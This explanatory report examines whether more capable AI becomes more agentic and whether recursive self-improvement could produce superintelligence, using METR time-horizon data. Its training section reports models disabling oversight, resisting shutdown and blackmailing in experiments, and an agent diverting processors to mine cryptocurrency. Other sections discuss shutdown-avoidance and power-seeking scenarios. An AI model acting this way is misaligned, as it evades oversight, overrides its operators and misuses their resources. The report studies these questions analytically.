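# Does AI become more agentic as it becomes more capable, and would self-improving AI lead to superintelligence?

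## The two claims and the terms they use

Forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will soon far surpass people tend to rest on two linked claims. The first is that AI systems take more action on their own as they become more capable. The second is that AI systems able to do AI research will improve their successors, which will improve theirs, in a loop that ends, perhaps quickly, in superintelligence: AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual work. The second claim is at least sixty years old, and for most of that time there was nothing to test it on. Now there is. AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

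### Capability, agency, autonomy and initiative

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, and researchers usually measure it by success on tasks. For example, an assistant, human or artificial, that books an employer's travel needs the capability to find a flight, fill in the booking form and pay. Agency is the degree to which a system pursues goals by planning and acting over many steps, adjusting as it goes. If the flight sells out halfway through the booking, an assistant with more agency finds another one and changes the hotel reservation to match. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving each step, so it depends on permission as well as ability. The employer can hand over a credit card or insist on seeing every booking first, and the assistant is equally skilled either way. Initiative is a tendency to take consequential actions that nobody asked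 for, such as buying a ticket to a conference after noticing it in the employer's calendar.

Goal-directedness is harder to see from outside. Suppose an employer asks two assistants to find the cheapest fare. Both could compare forty combinations of dates and airports, but one does so and the other takes the first result. The first is more goal-directed because it makes fuller use of its capabilities to pursue the employer's goal.

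A machine can also have one of these properties without the others. A thermostat runs for years without anyone's approval but can do almost nothing. A translation program may outperform most human translators and never do anything except translate the sentence it is given. The first claim is therefore several claims, and evidence for one of them can be worthless for another. For example, we can't tell from a rising test score whether companies will trust a system with a credit card, or from how often they do so whether the system would buy a ticket without being asked.

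### How developers make an AI agent

A present-day agent starts as a language model, a large neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text in a huge amount of writing. This stage, called pretraining, gives the network a great deal of knowledge, but the network can only use it to continue a text plausibly.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and training adjusts the network to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Scoring can be automatic in mathematics and programming, because software can compare an answer with the correct one or run a program's tests. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits this method with a number of recent gains in coding and mathematics, but warns that gains on checkable tasks need not carry over to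 everything else that self-improvement would require. Chan and colleagues, who are far more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, also say that how widely the method generalises is an open question.

The trained model still only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers place it inside an ordinary program that runs a loop:

1. The program gives the model a goal and a description of the tools available, such as a web browser or a command line.
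2. The model produces a tool call, a piece of text in a format that the program recognises.
3. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model works from.
4. The program runs the model again, and so on until the model produces a final answer, a limit on time or money runs out, or a person steps in.

For the trip, the first pass might produce a flight search, the next a choice among the results, and a later one the payment. Much of an agent's autonomy depends on the surrounding program. Developers can make that program pause for approval before any payment, or leave out the payment tool, without changing the model.

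A common measure of how much such an agent can handle is its time horizon, the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the agent runs. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may finish an eight-hour task in twenty minutes or fail at it after five.

### Good's argument of 1965

Several people anticipated the idea behind the second claim. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann supposed that machines that build other machines have a critical level of complexity. Below that level each machine can only make something simpler than itself, while above it the process can become "explosive", as *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts. Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) also lists a 1951 remark by Alan Turing that thinking machines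 would soon outstrip human powers, and a 1959 sketch of the idea by the statistician I. J. Good.

The version that everyone cites is Good's second attempt, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It takes up only a few lines. Written out as premises, with the unstated ones marked, it runs:

1. Suppose there is an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
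2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it is among the skills at which the machine surpasses people.
3. The machine can therefore design a machine better than itself.
4. (Unstated) Each better machine can design a better one in turn, by steps that do not dwindle away.
5. (Unstated) Nothing other than skill at design becomes the limit.
6. There follows an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

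Step 3 needs some support, because being better than people at design does not obviously mean being able to improve on oneself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argues that if people designed the first machine, then designing it is within human ability, and a better designer can go beyond what people can design.

Good did state premise 2, but it follows from his definition of the machine, which surpasses people at everything and therefore at machine design. Real systems are superb at some things and poor at others, so whether they are superb at AI research has to be measured. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies the repetition in premise 4. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may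 not if ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of inputs such as data or computing power.

There is also an oddity in where the argument begins. Good's ultraintelligent machine is already a superintelligence in the sense used today, so he was asking what happens after the point that most people now argue about reaching. The modern claim starts from something much weaker, AI systems that match people at AI research, and has correspondingly more to prove. (Good expected his machine by 2000 and thought it would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He was wrong about the date and, so far, looks right about the circuitry.)

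### Recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Cunningham and colleagues say its origin is unclear, but that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised it and plausibly coined it. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, used it to define a "seed AI", a system designed to understand and improve itself. In his default scenario, a single seed AI rewrites itself into a superintelligence, and he thought this would most likely happen extremely quickly. In a December 2008 blog post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he went further and argued that a process good at improving other processes, once turned on itself, should either stall or accelerate explosively, and was very unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace.

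Good described a machine that makes better machines, and Yudkowsky added that it would also get better at making improvements. Zhang and colleagues distinguish a weak form of self-improvement, in which a system gets better at its tasks by a fixed procedure and the gains tail off, from a strong form, in which the procedure also gets better. They place virtually all current language models and agents in the weak category. This judgment mostly concerns systems that modify themselves. A company also improves the procedure when its models help its researchers find better training methods and its next models help them more, though people still do part of the work.

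Current usage is looser than Yudkowsky's. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines the term on his blog as AI systems helping to train their successors, and Salvaggio reasonably asks what the "self" in it refers to. Ord deliberately defines it broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work and cases where the gains soon taper off. The broad sense is the useful one here. It means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones, whether or not people take part and however large or small the gains are.

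### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers turned Good's few lines into an argument with three premises that can be challenged separately. He uses AI for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ for one that exceeds the most intelligent person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will soon be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will soon be AI++. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", by which he means disasters, a lack of desire to continue, or active prevention. "Soon" can mean decades.

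The step from AI to AI+ depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain into a computer doesn't qualify, because past some point, improving the method would only make the copy more faithful. He thinks machine learning does qualify, and since developers now build AI that way, this premise looks more plausible than it did in 2010.

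The problematic step is the one from AI+ to AI++. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting level. So premise 4 requires that improvement continues and that the gains don't shrink too fast.

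Supporters and critics largely agree that this is the crux. Chalmers himself suggests that an opponent's most promising line is to deny the proportionality thesis. In the abstract of a later paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky names the returns on reinvesting cognitive gains as the key issue. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects the argument, saying it relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

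Chalmers also argued that the argument requires only some capacity that amplifies itself, not a single quantity called intelligence. Programming ability is one example, where having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with still more. Other abilities then explode only to the extent that they rise with that capacity, which he thought more likely for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. So AI research skill could, in principle, grow explosively while many other abilities do not.

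### From feedback loop to intelligence explosion

Four different things go by the name of recursive self-improvement in current debate, and Cunningham and colleagues separate them.

A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output returns to it as an input. Chan and colleagues give the example of better computer chips running better chip-design tools, a loop that has not produced an explosion. Most technologies arguably have such loops.

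Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI systems can do all the work of AI research at least as well as people, at no greater cost. The definition depends only on what the systems can do, so regulation or slow adoption could mean that people still do some of the research long afterwards.

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing hardware. Suppose a company with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips doubles the efficiency of its AI software in six months. If the next doublings also take six months each, growth is exponential but its rate is constant. If they take seven months and then eight, progress is slowing. The acceleration is self-sustaining only if they take less time, such as five months and then four. Rapid progress by itself is weak evidence of this, since spending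 and hardware have been growing rapidly too. Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee it either, because the feedback from better AI would still have to be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Recent authors define the last term, "intelligence explosion", differently. For Cunningham and colleagues, it is growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Yudkowsky gave the classic illustration in 1996, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. AI researchers double computing speed in two years, which makes them faster, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. No physical process can do this, so the model must stop fitting before growth becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects otherwise. For Chan and colleagues, the term means something that could happen, an AI-driven acceleration that compresses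 years of AI progress into months or less. The rest of this report uses Chan and colleagues' definition.

In that sense, an explosion does not require self-sustaining acceleration. A sudden large increase in the number of automated researchers could produce several years of progress in a few months, even if progress then slowed. Progress can also accelerate too gradually to be called an explosion, as it would if the doubling time fell from ten years to nine.

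### The links between capability and superintelligence

Most current argument is about software progress, meaning improvements in algorithms, data and training methods that give more capability from the same hardware. A company can put an improved model to work on research almost at once, while new chips wait on factories that take years to build. The path from today's systems to superintelligence then has six links, and each could hold while the next one fails:

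1. More capable systems have more agency: they can plan and act over longer tasks.
2. People give those systems more autonomy, or the systems take more initiative.
3. AI systems do a growing share of AI research, up to full automation.
4. Automated research speeds up AI progress as a whole, despite limits on research compute (the computing power available for experiments), on data and on time.
5. Each generation of AI adds enough to the next to offset the growing difficulty of new ideas, and the generation time, the time it takes to go once round the loop, is short enough for years of progress to fit into months.
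6. The gains spread from AI research to nearly all other intellectual work, and go far beyond the best people in it.

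## Arguments that more capable AI becomes more agentic, and arguments against

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that even very advanced AI would probably be a tool rather than an agent. He compared it to Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but does not drive the car. On his account, tools and agents both work out which action would best serve some aim, but a tool describes that action to a person, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can always choose which of these happens, AI could become far more capable without becoming more agentic.

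### Usefulness and competition

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, quotes Karnofsky's proposal and argues that agents would outcompete tools. A person who has to approve every action becomes the bottleneck. In high-frequency trading, for example, if a human overseer takes up half the time of each decision, improving the algorithm can at most double the overall speed.

As AI improves, the incentive to stop having a person check its work grows. Suppose an AI system drafts a document in sixty minutes and a person checks it in ten. Dropping the check cuts the job from seventy minutes to sixty, which is hardly worth the risk. If a better system drafts the document in one minute, dropping the check cuts the job from eleven minutes to one. The check may also become less useful. Gwern gives the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first,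 grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that the programs suggested, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and how long to spend on a problem should learn more than one that gets a fixed dataset. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, started by learning to predict the moves in human games, but it went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, likewise argue that every action tests an expectation about the world, and that the system can learn from the result when it differs from the expectation.

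There is a short proof that an agent can't be worse than a tool, because it can always refrain from acting, which makes it a tool. But as Gwern says, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to refrain. Agents are also harder to build and can take much more computation to train. Language models are a mixed case, since much of their knowledge comes from pretraining, in which they take no actions.

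The economic argument is a strong case that agents would be useful, but people may not permit everything that is useful. Saving ten minutes is worth little if an unchecked mistake costs a million dollars. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but insists that the pressure to adopt them will always exist. The argument is also about what developers build and what users want, so it is no reason to think that a capable model would start doing things nobody wanted.

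### Obstacles in long tasks

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares argues that developers who want systems to finish long tasks can't avoid making them agentic. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI.

Soares starts from the fact that nobody can foresee every obstacle to a long project. For illustration, suppose a task has a hundred steps, each with a 2% chance of going wrong in a way the plan did not allow for. A system that can only follow its original plan will finish about 13% of the time, while one that recovers from nine out of ten of these surprises will finish about 82% of the time. To recover, a system has to notice the problem and find another route to the same target. Soares describes a system that does this reliably as "wanting" the target in a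 behaviourist sense. He is describing how the system behaves and makes no claim about its feelings or inner workings.

Soares admits that the argument so far is close to a tautology. Agency means pursuing goals over many steps and adjusting along the way, so any system that can finish long tasks in an unpredictable world has a good deal of it. The point is still useful. A later review of Soares's post observes that people worried about AI risk were reassured that language models did not seem to try hard at long-term goals, while investors saw this as a defect to fix. Fixing it would remove that reason for reassurance.

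Soares then claims, with what he says is even less argument, that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it towards. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want good food, warm nights and admiring friends, and they invented contraception. If a system became very good at getting past obstacles while aiming at the wrong target, an attempt to shut it down would be another obstacle for it to get past.

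This second claim is much less secure, because a system can pursue a goal within a task without having a goal of its own. Readers of the post objected that a system can be good at answering "which action would lead to the most X?" without wanting X, and may answer just as well about Y. Another reader replied by citing an earlier comment by Soares, who had argued that the world is too large and chaotic to plan everything in advance. Even a chess program has to reassess the board after every move, so whatever steers a long project has to keep working toward the goal throughout. That seems right, but it leaves open where the goal comes from. In a typical present-day agent, the surrounding program supplies the goal as text, and changing the text changes the goal.

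### Training

LawZero, a non-profit developing a non-agentic alternative called Scientist AI, offers one account of how a model could acquire goals that nobody gave it. Its *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, which developers create by running a model in a loop until its task is done, from implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

LawZero argues that implicit agency starts in pretraining. The model learns to imitate human writing, much of which expresses goals, some of them bad. LawZero also connects cases of models resisting shutdown with the fact that people generally don't want to die. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for results, which moves it away from predicting the full range of human text and towards behaving like a single coherent agent with a strategy. Developers now get much of their progress in areas such as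 coding from reinforcement learning. If LawZero is right, the training that makes models better at difficult tasks also strengthens whatever goals they have picked up.

LawZero cites as evidence experiments in which models disabled oversight mechanisms or resorted to blackmail. It also cites a December 2025 report by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. LawZero concedes that the experiments were partly contrived, and that Anthropic's model Claude stopped blackmailing when researchers directed it to put ethical principles first.

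This argument doesn't prove that a model that imitates goals also has them. Human writing contains every kind of goal, many of them opposed to one another. A model that imitates it well can write as many kinds of people, but that doesn't imply any particular goal. Reinforcement learning does narrow the range, but it mostly rewards success at the tasks that developers set. Most of the studies that LawZero draws on found signs of unintended goals without establishing which part of training, if any, caused them. The Alibaba incident is harder to dismiss as an artefact of a test, though a single incident can't show that such behaviour becomes more common as models improve.

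### Coherence and instrumental convergence

An older argument comes from rational choice theory. Suppose a travel assistant prefers flight A to flight B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any ticket for one it prefers. If it starts with a ticket for A, it will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. It ends up with its original ticket and three dollars less.

An assistant whose preferences don't go round in a circle is safe from this particular loss. In the 1940s John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a far more general result. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a few conditions of this sort, it chooses as though it were maximising expected utility. That is, there is some function *u* that assigns a number to each outcome *o*, and the agent picks the action *a* with the largest value of

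Σ p(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*),

where p(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action. Coherence arguments apply this to AI. More capable systems should make fewer choices that throw resources away for nothing, so they should look more and more like maximisers of some fixed utility function, and the function looks a lot like a goal.

However, the theorem assumes an agent with preferences over outcomes. A translation program has no preferences about tickets, so nobody can extract a dollar from it by offering swaps. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who wrote about goals and agency in 2020, also points out that practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. The translation program, for example, maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever sentence it produces and 0 to everything else. Coherence arguments therefore show how an agent must behave to avoid certain losses,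 but they don't show that a capable system has to be an agent.

Instrumental convergence is the idea, best known from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own intelligence and acquiring resources. An agent might therefore try to improve itself as a means to its final goal, whatever that goal is. *Tools want to become agents* extends the idea to tools. If an owner asks a tool AI for the best plan that uses the owner's resources, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may well involve putting the AI in charge of something, though the owner could still reject it.

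Even among agents, the tendency to seek power and resources may be weak. An assistant whose only goal is to book a seat on tonight's flight has no use for a data centre that takes two years to build. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow analysed agents with randomly selected desires and found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and give it more options later. These biases make such choices more likely than chance, but fall far short of making a grab for power likely. However, people won't give AI systems random goals. They will want help with things like making money and winning elections, for which resources and influence are very useful. Instrumental convergence is therefore a good reason to worry about a capable agent with large, open-ended goals, but it is not a reason to expect that a capable system will be that kind of agent.

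### Agency as a design choice

The most direct objection to the claim is that people decide how much agency to build. This is clearly true of the program around the model, but less clearly true of the model itself. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't make AIs docile tools just by wishing it, and that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective.

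Ngo took a middle position. He argued that agency doesn't simply emerge from intelligence, because it consists of particular abilities that training has to select for. He could imagine language models that answer questions no person can answer but have almost no agency. He compared them to the human visual system, which does very sophisticated processing but hardly pursues goals. But he also thought that intelligence makes the components of agency easier to acquire, and that economic pressure would push researchers towards the training methods that produced the most agentic systems.

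When Ngo wrote, it was very uncertain which methods would work best. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that involve planning and tools, so they are deliberately applying the selection that he thought necessary. Agency is still a design choice, but the industry keeps choosing to make models more agentic.

### Goals inside and outside the task

Even if training produces systems that pursue results persistently, their goals might not extend beyond the task. Ngo gives the example of an AI that is rewarded for each mathematics problem it solves and never has a chance to seize more computers during training. It may have learned to solve problems by any means possible or just by thinking about them, and its training record would be the same either way.

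Ngo suggests that the narrower goal may be the more natural one. Someone who wants to put a cup on a table, and somehow discovers that this requires world peace, would give up on the cup. They would do so because the goal only made sense in an ordinary context and they can tell they have left it, not because they are especially concerned about safety. An AI that learned to follow human instructions would need a fair amount of the same common sense. But goals that form in a small setting can also grow in scope. Ngo notes that some people spend their lives trying to change the whole world, or care what happens centuries from now, though evolution never selected anyone for doing so.

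Developers can also influence which kind of goal an AI ends up with. The review of Soares's post mentions two possibilities: a system might want to act with integrity more strongly than it wants to finish the task, or developers might shape its wants so that they don't include turning on people, even in new situations. One proposal for the latter is to reward steps instead of results. In a six-month project, for instance, a person could score each hour of the AI's work by how sensible it seemed. The AI would learn to take steps that a reviewer approves of, and would have less reason to care about the outcome six months away. It might also do the project worse, since reviewers will sometimes mark down a good step they don't understand. Nobody knows how much worse it would do on really difficult work, and if the difference is large, competition will push developers back towards rewarding results.

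### Skill without goals, and degrees of agency

Some very capable systems have hardly any agency, so agency does not always come with capability. Chai and Railton give the examples of image classifiers and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and takes no other action. They add that even today's agents mostly get their end goals from people and choose only their plans and sub-goals. AlphaFold is weaker evidence that AI research can be done without agency, because somebody has to choose each experiment based on the results of the last one, and Chai and Railton themselves call inquiry a form of agency.

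Examples like these suggest that agency has several parts, which need not increase together. *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, proposes five dimensions. Goal-directedness, in its minimal form, means seeking out certain states and maintaining them against disturbance. (This is looser than the sense used elsewhere in this report, which is how far a system uses its capabilities towards its assigned goal.) Autonomy means starting to act without a prompt and relying on learning more than on what the designer built in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without a person in between. Planning is how far ahead the system can organise its actions. Intentionality means acting for reasons, which on Dung's account may require the ability to reflect on them.

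Dung thinks that any agent must have at least minimal goal-directedness, but that in principle a system can score high on any of the other four dimensions and low on the rest. He expects planning over long periods to correlate strongly with general intelligence. But a language model that only produces text has almost no efficacy, however intelligent it is, and someone can quickly change that by connecting it to a bank account. On Dung's account, one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. So the question of whether models are becoming more agentic may have no single answer.

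Ngo lists six traits of agency: awareness of being part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their consequences, sensitivity to large-scale and long-term effects, coherence and flexibility. He treats each as a matter of degree. A satellite navigation system chooses by consequences to a limited extent, since it reroutes drivers around traffic, but it has little of the other five traits. The systems in the more alarming scenarios have all six, but an AI could be excellent at planning and highly flexible while pursuing no goal beyond its current task.

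### People and tools as one system

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not a property that an AI model has, whether in one dimension or several. They also argue that agency is inseparable from who is accountable for what happens. They compare a person walking, a person driving a car and a person behind the wheel of a "self-driving" car that a company designed. Control and accountability are divided differently in each case, and after an accident with the self-driving car people argue about who is to blame. On this view, it is nonsensical to talk of models with "increasing agency", and companies can use such talk to shift blame from themselves to their products.

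The warning about blame is a good one whatever agency turns out to be. But as an objection to the claim that capability brings agency, the argument works only if agency means permission to act. Whether a model can finish an eight-hour programming task without help does not depend on whom a court would hold liable for the bugs. Permission does depend on the people around a system. Timaite and Castelle note that California has both granted and revoked permission for autonomous vehicles to operate, so a car's legal status can change without any change in the car.

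### Three versions of the claim

Once we separate ability, permission and initiative, the claim that more capable AI becomes more agentic turns into three claims that researchers can test.

1. More capable models can act alone for longer. This is the version that Soares's argument about obstacles supports best, along with Dung's expectation about planning. Time horizons are the usual measure. The claim would be in trouble if models kept getting better at short, difficult questions while making no progress on long tasks.

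2. People allow more capable models to act alone for longer. Here the main support is Gwern's argument from competition. The relevant evidence is what people do, such as how often they approve actions one by one, which tools they connect and what the law lets them delegate. If people went on checking every step even when models rarely made mistakes, this version would be false.

3. More capable models act more on their own initiative, taking consequential actions that nobody asked for. This depends on LawZero's account of training, or on instrumental convergence in systems that already have far-reaching goals, so it has the weakest theoretical support of the three. The opposite is quite possible, because a more capable model may also be better at understanding what people do and don't want it to do.

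## How long models can work alone, and how much freedom people give them

That more capable models can act alone for longer is the easiest of the three versions of the claim to test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has measured time horizons for models released since 2019, and the longest have grown from a few seconds to at least 16 hours. There is less data on how much freedom people give models, and most of it comes from the models' developers.

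### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent attempts the same task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools, and software scores the results. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

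METR then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. If *t* is the time a person needs, one way to write the agent's chance of success is

p(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)ᵇ).

*H* is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *H*. The exponent *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the formula gives 0.8, and how far it is below *H* depends on *b*. For an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour if *b* is 1 and fifteen minutes if *b* is 0.5.

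A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length, even at its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem. This resembles the work in Soares's argument, which is full of obstacles, so a longer horizon is good evidence of more agency, at least in software.

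### From seconds to 16 hours

In March 2025 METR estimated that horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. After it added longer tasks in January 2026, the recent trend looked much steeper. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for those from 2025 alone. Annual growth had risen from roughly threefold to roughly tenfold. The table gives some of METR's measurements, several of them taken from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

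| Model | METR added it | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

According to a METR employee's post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the older trend would have put the leading model at somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview was close to that by May.

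Horizons have also risen along with general capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, began rising about twice as fast in early 2024, around when horizons also sped up. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the speed-up mainly to developers doing more reinforcement learning, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training uses a sizeable share of their computing power. METR's later tests showed little sign of a slowdown. In June, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to be roughly on trend, and in November METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

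### Uncertainty about the longest horizons

To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the agent fails. If the agent passes nearly all of them, the estimate depends on a handful of results. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task set it used for these readings. When METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities.

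The human times for long tasks are also uncertain, because paying an expert to work for days is expensive. When METR (2026) revised the task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different assumptions about these times. If METR's times were all too long or too short by about as much as individual people differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%, since a task that some people fail probably takes longer than the successful times suggest.

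The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every task's estimated length by the same factor raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, whose faster times would make those tasks look too short and change the slope.

Some doublings also take more improvement than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It finds that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A model passing through that lower range would therefore seem to improve faster than it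 really did. This can't explain the growth in the table, because every model in it was already well past 30 minutes.

### Messy work and the 80% horizon

METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs, with complete instructions and a definite test of success. The people METR times have no more background knowledge than the agent. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who may need far longer than someone who already knows the project.

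Agents do worse when the work is messier or graded less mechanically. For example, METR's *Notes* describe a study in which maintainers of real software projects would have rejected about half of the code changes written by AI agents, though all the changes had passed the automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

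In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

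A 50% success rate is also too low for much unattended work. It may be fine for a programming task whose result takes a minute to check, but not for paying invoices. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons show very similar trends, but readers of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had begun to grow more slowly than the 50% horizon in early 2026. If so, *b* in the formula would be falling, and task length would be a poorer guide to whether the newest models succeed. The difference could also be noise in the highest 50% readings, as some METR staff suspected.

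Data from inside companies suggest a much larger problem. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared such internal data with METR-style horizons he extrapolated from models' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take people about twelve minutes.

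Naam is right that a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do two days of a professional's ordinary work. But his ratios probably overstate the gap in ability. Some real requests are vague or impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of requests, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Researchers may also give better agents harder tasks, which would hold the success rate down even as the agents improved.

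### How much freedom users give agents

The most detailed public data on how much autonomy people give AI agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions. Part of the study measures how long Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median stretch was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The longest stretches, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

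By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch to approving everything automatically. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for problems instead of checking each step. That seems plausible, though people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

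None of this shows that people gave Claude more freedom because it had become more capable. The longest stretches grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that growing trust, more ambitious projects and improvements to the product all contributed. The best evidence for a link with capability comes from Anthropic's staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the staff were also gaining experience over those months.

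Among outside customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, so people may supervise less closely just where the work is hardest to check. Most use was still fairly cautious. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. (Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see every safeguard its customers had in place.)

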